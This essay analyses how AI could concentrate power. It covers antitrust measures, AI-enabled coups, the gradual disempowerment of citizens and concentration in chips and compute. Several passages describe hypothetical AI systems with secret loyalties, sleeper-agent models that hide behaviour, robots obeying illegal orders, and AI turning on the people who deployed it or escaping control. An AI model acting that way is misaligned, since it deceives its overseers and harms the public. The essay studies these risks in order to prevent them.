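# How AI Systems and Governments Concentrate Power, and How Public Trust Responds

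## What concentrated power is, and how to tell how concentrated it is

Power is concentrated when a few actors make decisions that bind or strongly affect many people. Absolute monarchies, one-party states and industrial monopolies are familiar examples, and researchers now study how artificial intelligence (AI) might create others. A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. Governments use such models to watch people, decide cases and plan military operations. Some researchers forecast that AI will one day do so much of the work of employees, officials and soldiers that a small group could govern without them.

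How concentrated power is, whether anyone can check the people who hold it, and whether the public trusts those people are separate questions, though writers on the subject often treat them as one. Public trust can be high in a country where power is very concentrated and low in one where it is widely spread.

### Power and its kinds

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to AI governance by defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Under this definition, an actor also has power if its opponents never resist because they don't find out what is happening.

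Power comes in several kinds. Economic power is control over the terms on which other people work, buy and sell. Political power is the ability to make rules and have them enforced. Military power is the ability to use force. Informational power, which Stead and Hobbs call epistemic, is influence over what people know and believe. An actor can have a lot of one kind and almost none of another. The world's largest retailer, for example, has great economic power but no army.

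One kind of power can be used to gain another, though, and this is much of the worry. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a loop in which wealth buys political influence, control of a government or a leading company makes it easier to get rich and to steer what people hear, and a confused public is worse at stopping either. The four kinds have no common unit, so nobody can add them up into a single score.

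### When concentration becomes extreme

Concentration comes in degrees, and most of it is ordinary. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for a scenario that meets three conditions together:

- AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power.
- That actor uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

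The conditions exclude many cases. A company that builds a far better model than its rivals and sells it to everyone at a fair price gains power but disempowers nobody. If a junta takes over a country with the help of AI surveillance and falls three years later, it has disempowered people but has not entrenched itself. Even a lasting AI-run dictatorship in one mid-sized country would not qualify, because Stead and Hobbs are concerned with a global risk. They still take the excluded cases seriously, writing that repressive regimes and severe inequality already do serious harm and kill people.

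Entrenchment is the hardest condition to apply because it depends on whether a regime can be reversed in the future, which people living under a new regime will seldom know. The definition therefore works better for sorting forecasts than for assessing the present.

Hadshar uses an even stricter definition, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, even seizing the US government would be only a step on the way, since no institution today makes all of those decisions. Present institutions are some distance from meeting either definition.

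### Concentrated power and illegitimate power

Power is legitimate when its holder gained it and uses it under rules that the people subject to it have good reason to accept. Legitimacy is separate from how few people hold the power. An elected government's command of the armed forces is extremely concentrated, yet most citizens of democracies think it rightful. If fifty local militias each extort one valley, their power is dispersed but illegitimate.

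Coups are the clearest case of power that is both concentrated and illegitimate. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours cites a 1981 coup in Ghana that ten soldiers carried out. But power can also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability). *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the ‘overnight’ and accidental* (Angelo, 2026) reports his unease at how suddenly, and with how little design, power had concentrated in his industry. No one broke a rule to gain that power, so it was not usurped, but no electorate chose these executives to make such far-reaching decisions. Whether their power is legitimate depends largely on what they do with it and on who can stop them.

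In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar argued that rising economic inequality and a slow loss of people's ability to understand events could be as dangerous as a deliberate grab for power, such as a coup. Looking only for people who are trying to seize power would miss both.

### What makes a check work

A check is an arrangement by which someone independent can learn of a decision, contest it, and stop or punish it. It requires information about the decision, independence from the person who makes it, authority to act, and time to act before the result is beyond repair. The check fails if any one of these is lacking, however strong the others are.

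Merger control in the United States has all four elements. Two federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, review large mergers. They get information from the companies, which must notify them before closing a deal. Their authority comes from antitrust law, which lets them ask a court to block the deal.

A waiting period gives staff time to review a merger, but its value depends on how well they can use it. *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025), a memo to FTC staff, notes that the agency's notification office normally receives filings for 35 to 50 transactions a week. In one week of February 2025, it received filings for about 200 as companies hurried to file before new forms came in. Although the law was the same that week, reviewers had perhaps a fifth of the usual attention to give each deal.

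The FTC's loss of independence is more lasting. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Department of Justice already was. The agency keeps its filings, powers and waiting period, but it has partly lost the ability to oppose a merger that the president wants. States can still challenge mergers under their own antitrust laws or the federal ones, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains.

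Fast AI progress would strain the requirement of time first. Hadshar's profile includes a forecast in which change comes too quickly for election cycles to have much influence. Voters in that scenario keep their independence and formal authority, but the decisions that mattered are years old by the time they vote.

### Trust, trustworthiness and anxiety

Trust is the willingness to leave a decision to someone you cannot fully monitor. Trustworthiness means deserving that trust by being competent, honest and accountable. Anxiety about AI is worry about what AI may do or what people may use it for, and it need not be directed at a particular institution.

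Suppose a city benefits office uses an AI system to flag claims that look fraudulent, and a clerk reviews every flag before the office stops a payment. Claimants rightly trust the office. In March the director ends the clerks' review to save money. The office is now less trustworthy, but claimants trust it as much as before because nobody outside knows about the change. In June a newspaper prints the story and trust collapses, although the office is no worse than it was in May. In July a new director restores the review and publishes the error rate. The office deserves trust again, but claimants take a long time to give it.

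Then in the autumn, an AI-run cyberattack shuts down a hospital in another country. Claimants become more anxious about AI, but their opinion of the benefits office doesn't change. The office's power has stayed the same throughout, because it decides the same claims about the same people under the same law. Answers to a survey question about "trust in AI" could reflect the June scandal, the cyberattack, or both, so the wording of such questions is very important.

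### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists have a standard measure of concentration for one kind of power, that of firms in a market. This measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares, in percentage points. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero.

Take a market in which four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The index is

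40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader, with 40 percent of sales, contributes more than half of the score. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which here is about 3.3.

US enforcers call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, and one of six scores 1,667. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* is part of the merger guidelines that the two agencies issued in 2023 and still use. Under it, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², or 2*ab*. If the 20 percent and 10 percent firms in the example merged, the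 index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400, and the presumption would apply.

The agencies also presume harm when a merged firm would have more than 30 percent of the market and the index would rise by more than 100. The new firm in the example would have exactly 30 percent, so this presumption would not apply. The 30 percent figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court case about two Philadelphia banks. *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026), a Federalist Society panel description, shows that the presumption is still disputed. Defenders say that it gives businesses predictability and lets regulators identify harmful mergers with few resources. Critics say that it relies on outdated economics and places a heavy burden on companies based on little evidence. In 2026 several state attorneys general relied on it to oppose a merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, with estimated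 shares starting at roughly 27 percent.

The agencies set the 1,800 line in 1982, raised it in 2010 and returned to it in 2023, so it reflects their judgement about risk rather than a natural boundary. The presumption applies only to mergers, and companies can rebut it. It is not illegal for a market to stand at 3,000, and a firm that reaches a 40 percent share by making a better product does not trigger the test.

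### What market shares leave out

If the four firms above sold AI services, the smallest, with 10 percent of sales, could train a model far stronger than anything its rivals have and keep it for its own use. It would then have exclusive access, meaning that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. It could use the model to speed up its research, find weaknesses in other people's software or plan its lobbying. The index would still be 3,000 because the firm's sales had not changed.

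If the firm then stops selling altogether to devote its computers to the secret model, the other three divide the market at about 44, 33 and 22 percent, and the index rises to roughly 3,580. The firm with the strongest model would have a market share of zero, and someone reading the index would conclude that the three remaining sellers had gained power.

The example is simplified, but companies already take its first step by deploying some models without releasing them to the public, according to Hadshar's profile. How much power this gives them depends on how far ahead the private models are and how long the lead lasts, and sales figures measure neither.

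The index has other gaps that are more familiar to antitrust lawyers. The score depends on how the market is defined, so a firm with 40 percent of the market for AI coding tools may have 2 percent of the market for all software. The index doesn't show whether rivals that look independent rely on the same few suppliers of chips and computing capacity. It also doesn't account for who controls each firm, so a company controlled outright by one founder counts the same as a cooperative with ten thousand voting members if their sales are equal. The index can't measure government power, because courts, police forces and armies have no market shares.

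The agencies may instead count the significant competitors when market shares are hard to measure or when a wide gap separates the leaders from the rest. A similar approach would suit frontier AI better than the HHI does. Analysts would ask how many organisations can run a model at the highest level of capability, how many months behind the next organisation is, who inside each organisation decides on the model's use, and whether anyone outside could refuse or replace those people. The answers would be rougher than an index, and companies would have to disclose information they now keep private.

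### How distributed power still is

Hadshar's profile gives a baseline for judging forecasts of extreme concentration. No country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

The figure for countries needs a small correction, because the United States earns slightly more than a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output for 2025 at $118.2 trillion. The Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026) puts US output at $31.5 trillion a year in the last quarter of 2025, which is between 26 and 27 percent of that total. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences between countries, no country earns more than a quarter. China has the largest economy on that measure, with a share of about a fifth, and leads the United States by $11.7 trillion in the 2026 projections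 that Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026) reproduces.

The figure for companies is more reliable. Hadshar used Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion was about 0.6 percent of world GDP. Amazon has since overtaken it, with revenue of more than $700 billion in 2025 (Fortune 2026), but the share is still about 0.6 percent. Even this overstates a company's share of the world economy, because revenue includes what the company pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value that each producer adds. Fortune also compares the combined revenue of the 500 largest companies, $43.1 trillion, to more than a third of world GDP, which overstates their share for the same reason.

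One can also calculate the HHI for countries, using shares of world output instead of market shares. At market exchange rates, the result for 2025 is between 1,000 and 1,100, far below the threshold at which US enforcers would call a market highly concentrated. National output is not a market and a country is not a single actor, so the figure only illustrates how far the world economy is from having one owner.

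Political power and wealth both look unevenly spread. According to Hadshar, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and a little over two billion live in electoral democracies. The three richest men have around $1 trillion between them, while over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Global income inequality has been falling, however.

The baseline is most useful for assessing forecasts in which a company or country outgrows everyone else. Hadshar estimates that an actor would need more than half of world GDP before it could try this, which is about twice the current US share and about eighty times Amazon's share on the generous measure. People tracking output figures would have years of warning, unless growth became far faster than in any economy so far. They would have little or no warning if an actor seized power through military systems or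 by controlling what people know.

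## How AI could let a small group rule without other people's cooperation

Seizing a country by force takes soldiers, and keeping it also takes officials to collect taxes, police to make arrests, and workers to produce something worth taxing. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, and a ruler has to plan for that even in years when nobody does. Several forecasts about AI and power rest on the claim that machines could remove the risk of refusal by replacing them.

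### Why rulers need other people

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow describe this dependence with selectorate theory, which distinguishes two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy the coalition may be close to half of the voters, while in a junta it may be a few dozen officers.

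The size of the coalition affects how a leader buys support. A leader with $100 million to spend can give $100,000 to each member of a coalition of 1,000 people. With a coalition of 10 million, the same money comes to $10 each, so the leader does better to spend it on clinics, roads and courts that serve everyone. On this theory, democracies provide better public services even when their leaders are selfish, because those leaders need support from more people than they can afford to bribe.

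The size of the selectorate affects how risky it is to desert the leader for a challenger, because a deserter may not get a place in the challenger's coalition. If the challenger picks W members at random from a selectorate of S people, each person's chance of a place is W/S. With 1,000 places and a selectorate of a million, that chance is one in a thousand, so coalition members stay loyal even to a leader who keeps most of the money. Nobody can observe the size of a coalition directly, and political scientists dispute how well the theory fits the data.

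Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, likewise observe that even dictators rely on military personnel, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of these people, and after a coup the new ruler could also replace the plotters who helped. In the terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition could shrink towards a single person. Such a ruler would have no political need to provide public services or bribe supporters.

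### How much protection refusal gives

In a toy model, an illegal order is less likely to succeed the more people it needs. Suppose that the order takes N people to carry out, that each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing, and that a single refusal stops the plan. The probability that everyone complies is then 0.99 to the power N. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real army.

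The plan has about a 0.7 percent chance of succeeding with 500 people and about an 82 percent chance with 20. A plotter who could replace 480 of the 500 with obedient machines would therefore probably succeed, even though the remaining 20 people are as scrupulous as before.

The model is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the plan can survive ten refusals, a group of 500 succeeds about 99 percent of the time, because on average only five people refuse. The assumption that people decide independently matters just as much. If the 500 watch each other so closely that they all act alike, they might all refuse together 1 percent of the time and otherwise all comply. Each person still refuses 1 percent of the time, but the plan now succeeds 99 percent of the time, however many people it needs.

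In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Human soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so they watch each other and try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make them expect the coup to succeed. They capture the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or they call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has already agreed. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for support.

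A plotter with a tenth of the army can win in this way, even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers have no safe way to find out that they are the majority. So the toy model overstates how much protection a large army gives on the day of a coup. People's refusal to cooperate may matter more after the coup. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The country couldn't function without the people who had stopped cooperating, and Davidson thinks powerful AI might take their place.

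A thousand machines running the same AI model, given the same order in the same circumstances, will tend to respond alike, so whether they obey is closer to one decision than to a thousand. If the model is disposed to comply, adding more machines adds no safety. Some researchers want developers to forbid their models to help anyone seize power, because if the model is disposed to refuse, the whole force refuses.

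### Machines that obey one leader

Forethought's first concern is that institutions will replace staff with AI systems loyal to whoever runs the institution. In the report's hypothetical example, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival state. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. The developers train them to obey both the president and the law, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will carry out an illegal order.

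A leader could also gain from loyal AI systems even without robots. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on the office one by one, for instance by filling the courts with supporters. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Leaders who attempt this now depend on civil servants, who can delay an order, leak it or resign. These leaders also lack the staff to use all their legal powers. Cheap AI labour would let a government enforce every minor rule against its opponents while ignoring the same offences by its friends.

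Armies are slow to trust new machines, and robots that can do everything a soldier does may take a long time to arrive. Forecasts of full automation vary greatly, even within one survey. According to 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047, but in the same survey the date for automating all human occupations was 2116. The two questions sound nearly alike, so the 69-year gap is a reason to distrust both dates. Cost may be less of an obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1.

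Forethought replies that military competition will push armies to automate faster than they would like, and that a coup doesn't need a fully automated army. Davidson suggests that it would be enough for 10 percent of the machines to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

It is far from certain that the other forces would stand aside. The designers of the other machines could choose a different default, and human soldiers might intervene. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be. A coup by a minority of robots would have to overturn that expectation. Partial automation therefore makes a coup easier, but still difficult. The executive route, which needs office software rather than robots, could become possible much sooner.

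### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. Unlike a spy, a single disloyal model could be at work in many offices and armed units at once, since they may all run copies of the same few models.

There is some evidence that an AI model could secretly work for someone, but it is limited. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal an unwanted behaviour until a particular situation arises. These experiments don't show that a model could pursue a political goal on someone's behalf through years of varied work without being detected.

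Forethought argues that an army's tests of AI systems before purchase might fail if one developer were far ahead of everyone else, because only that developer would have the expertise to examine its own products. If several developers were at a similar level, independent experts could look for hidden loyalties, and one company's systems could monitor another's.

80,000 Hours notes that people may hesitate to attempt a coup with AI that could turn on them. But this deters only plotters who recognize the risk. Forethought points out that someone might launch a coup with AI systems that only seem loyal, succeed for a while, and then lose power to those systems.

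### Exclusive access and the size of an AI workforce

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI developer could command the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. It starts with the number of AI copies the developer could run, then multiplies by about five because software can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800.

The crucial assumption is that AI will by then get as much out of a given amount of computing as a human brain does. Estimates of the brain's computing run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the estimated number of AI workers also varies by a factor of 10,000. It ranges from about the population of Norway to more than ten times the world's current workforce. The estimate also assumes that the developer doesn't need its computers for anything else, such as serving customers or training the next model.

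Even the low figure, 5 million AI researchers, would be important if they were good enough, because it is a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide. Whoever had exclusive access to them could put them to work on weapons design, hacking or political strategy. In Forethought's most dramatic scenario, a company uses such a lead to build a private army of small drones in its own automated factories. Raising an army has always been slow and visible because it takes so many people, but in this scenario nobody outside the company would have to know.

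This scenario depends on one developer getting far ahead and staying there, which may not happen. 80,000 Hours describes several ways power could remain distributed. Using AI to improve AI might bring only modest gains, so that other developers catch up. Developers might rely less on enormous training runs and more on the computing a model uses while it answers, which more companies could afford. Competition for customers might keep the best models on sale to everyone.

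Forethought accepts that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but argues that company executives and senior officials could abuse their positions even if there were several. Whether rivalry helps depends on who is trying to seize power. A rival company with equally good AI could be a serious threat to a chief executive with a secret drone factory. Competition would do less to stop a president who buys from three companies, if all three agree to supply systems that put presidential orders first.

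The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another interview with Davidson, comes with an estimate of a 10 percent chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. There are no past AI-enabled coups to check this against. Powell and Thyne's data, which Forethought cites, include over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but all of them needed human soldiers. The estimate is best read as a judgement that an AI-enabled coup is unlikely but still well worth preventing.

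### States that stop needing their citizens

Citizens could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people both because elections and other formal procedures give citizens some control and because states need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. The paper suggests that this need may matter more than elections. It draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that depending on citizens made states more responsive to them. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has reason to extend political rights.

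AI could end a government's dependence on people's cooperation in a series of steps, none of which looks like a seizure of power. Companies replace workers because machines are cheaper. Income that used to be paid as wages goes to the owners of AI, and the government taxes their profits instead of wages. The government then gains less from educating people or keeping them healthy, and loses less if it takes away their rights. If it has also automated the police and the army, it doesn't need to worry much about protests or mutinies.

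Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and the resulting laws might be too complicated for anyone else to challenge. In the milder version of the forecast, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer and safer than before but have little influence over their government. In the absolute version, they struggle to get land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can pay more.

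Kulveit and colleagues think this process could pass control to AI systems that no human directs, rather than to a small group. Until then, the owners of AI companies and the heads of governments would gain much of the influence that other people lost.

The paper also suggests watching the share of US output that goes to labour, which was about 60 percent when the paper came out and had been stable for over a century. By that measure, the process had barely begun. A large and lasting fall would be evidence for the forecast, though the share could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

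Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. They predict that once AI does the work, the money will no longer depend on people, and powerful actors will stop investing in them. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

They consider the objection that some jobs will survive because customers want a human, as parents may always prefer human teachers. They answer that the demand for teachers won't matter if nobody has an incentive to fund schools. This answer is incomplete, because by their own account governments also respond to people who can vote them out, and parents vote. The forecast also assumes that elections would stop constraining governments once voters were no longer economically useful. That may be true, but it is a claim about politics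 that the economics of automation can't establish.

### What oil states show

Both works support their forecasts by drawing a comparison with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. These states often grow more slowly and govern worse than countries with varied economies, a pattern called the "resource curse". The economist Paul Krugman calls the curse a "familiar though controversial proposition", so the comparison relies on a disputed claim.

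Oil states also differ greatly from each other. The Intelligence Curse quotes political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income, slightly over $8,000 per person, between 1995 and 2014. Each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

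Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who fear an uprising build a welfare state to prevent one, as in Oman, while rulers who don't fear one enrich themselves, as in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine reply that concessions won under threat can be withdrawn later, and that AI would help a government detect and defeat uprisings before they became dangerous. If they are right, the future looks more like Equatorial Guinea than Oman. But then the argument depends mainly on automated repression and only secondarily on the change in tax revenue.

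Norway is harder for the theory to explain. It gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, while almost three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggest that revenue shares like these would signal that the intelligence curse was taking hold, but the two countries have similar shares and very different outcomes.

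The two countries differed in how they were governed. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is good news for established democracies, and it makes the forecast weakest for the countries that now lead in AI, provided their institutions are still sound when the money from AI arrives.

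Norway still relies on its citizens to do the country's work and pay most of its taxes, though, so its success doesn't show what a democracy would do if citizens contributed almost nothing. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI would keep improving. On the other hand, AI companies can move abroad, unlike oil fields, so governments may find AI profits harder to tax than oil. The record of oil states supports the modest conclusion that revenue that doesn't depend on citizens is dangerous where institutions are already weak.

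### Whether institutions could adapt in time

People who have power now, including voters, journalists and legislators, would try to keep it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that they might succeed through ordinary regulation and by redistributing the gains from automation. It mainly questions whether they could respond fast enough, and whether they would understand what was happening while they could still act.

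*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, imagines the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within a day would probably have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. Courts and parliaments would have to handle it with procedures designed for slower change.

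Their forecast may be wrong about the speed. The slower scenarios don't depend on it, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. A financial crash, a war or a political backlash could halt automation while citizens still had the power to change course. The scenario itself predicts mass unemployment, which is the kind of event that produces a backlash.

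Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country that held back from AI would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, so the most powerful economies might end up being those where people had the least say. They also argue that the economy, the state and culture may not keep each other in check, because influence between them can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Governments did eventually regulate tobacco, so the example shows that a check can fail but not that all of them will fail at once.

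Other critics think the forecasts are about the wrong danger. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one commenter argued that AI able to run an entire economy would already be dangerous enough to escape human control, and that this would matter far more than lost jobs. If the commenter is right, disputes over which humans control AI will be short-lived. They would still affect what happens before humans lose control, because people competing for power have a reason to deploy AI systems before they are safe.

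### When prevention centralises power

Some remedies could make the problem worse. If AI profits replace wages, the obvious response is for the government to tax the profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them. Redistribution could prevent poverty but still leave the government with a great deal of leverage over the recipients.

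Similarly, government supervision of AI companies makes a coup by a company executive harder but, as 80,000 Hours notes, may make one by government officials easier. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI-enabled coups* offered, as food for thought, a cynical scenario in which leaders "prevent" coups by installing their own allies to supervise the AI laboratories. Publicizing the risk of coups may also give ambitious people ideas or persuade them to grab power before somebody else does.

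Merging all frontier development into one national project would be the most extreme remedy. A sole developer wouldn't have to cut corners on safety to beat competitors, and it could spend more on protecting its models from foreign spies. But Forethought advises against a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. No outside developer would have the expertise to check the project's systems for secret loyalties. Without competitors, the project would have little reason to share its best models. The government and army would also depend on a single supplier, so one flaw or one disloyal model could affect everything they used.

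The forecasters mostly favour measures that spread power. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share the data centres and the chip supply chain, so that no single government controls both. Forethought wants developers to give several independent groups, including legislators from all the major parties, access to the strongest models or at least to records of their use. It doesn't recommend publishing everything, since some capabilities, such as weapons design, would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

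Forethought concedes that a leader bent on seizing power could first remove many of these protections, but says that some, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company, can't be changed by one side alone. It also expects many potential usurpers to be opportunists, who would take power if an easy chance came but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards to create one.

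## How a few companies come to control advanced AI

One developer can get far ahead of the others only if it has something they can't get. The scarcest resource in AI is computing power, or compute, which reaches developers through a chain of companies. A factory makes the chips, a cloud company installs them in data centres, a developer trains a model on them, and apps and websites bring the model to users. The chain has the fewest companies at its start. Stead and Hobbs illustrate this with figures for chipmaking, chip sales and cloud computing, though one of the figures doesn't match the available data.

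### Chips

Most companies that design advanced chips pay another company, called a foundry, to make them. Stead and Hobbs write that one foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Market researchers usually measure sales by all contract chipmakers, including sales of much simpler chips. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of these sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures that Focus Taiwan reported. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share at 73 percent in the first quarter, about ten times that of second-place Samsung. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a market with these shares scores about three times the threshold above which US antitrust enforcers call a market highly concentrated.

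Whether the 90 percent figure for TSMC's share is right depends on which chips count as the most advanced. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung began selling chips made with the newest process, known as 2-nanometre, in early 2026, when TSMC's first was still months away. If only 2-nanometre chips count, TSMC's share in the spring was zero. But making millions of chips is much harder than selling the first, and Tom's Hardware reports that no other foundry has competitive volume at the level of Nvidia's AI chips, so 90 percent is plausible for the chips AI developers use.

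A rival foundry would also need advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC both makes and packages chips, and it knows how much its customers need it. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said the company was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has a similar hold on its own customers. In the three months to 25 October 2026, its revenue from data centres was $107.6 billion, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, meaning it spent only about a quarter of its revenue on producing what it sold.

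Stead and Hobbs give Nvidia 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Measuring by value overstates Nvidia's share of computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit, but has valued the chips Google designs for itself at what Google pays its suppliers. If an Nvidia chip sells for $30,000 and an equally powerful Google chip costs Google $10,000, one of each would give Nvidia half of the computing power but 75 percent of the value.

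Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nvidia's share was therefore at most about 80 percent, and counting chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei lowers it further.

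New competitors to Nvidia struggle partly because programmers have spent years building on Nvidia's software. These competitors also need suppliers with spare capacity. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing.

Nvidia is vulnerable because four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, as Epoch AI notes, and some of them now make their own chips. Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy* calls the two companies Nvidia's toughest competition. Amazon's chips brought in "multiple billions" of dollars in 2025, and Google is supplying chips for data centres that Anthropic is building. This competition could reduce Nvidia's dominance, but it would strengthen two companies that already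 own a large part of the world's data centres.

### Data centres

The cloud computing figure is the one that doesn't match. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that those three, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent at the end of 2025. Meta owned about 10 percent and Oracle owned some too, so the other three must have owned less than about 61 percent. Stead and Hobbs may have applied a figure for all five companies to only three, since Epoch AI had earlier announced that the five controlled "about two-thirds".

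Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. All Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad.

AI companies do not always own the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google therefore supplies Anthropic and also competes with it through its own laboratory, Google DeepMind.

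The main barrier for newcomers is cost. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. A company that raised $10 billion could match that spending for less than four days.

### Training and models

Control is looser among the developers that train the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers:

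| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

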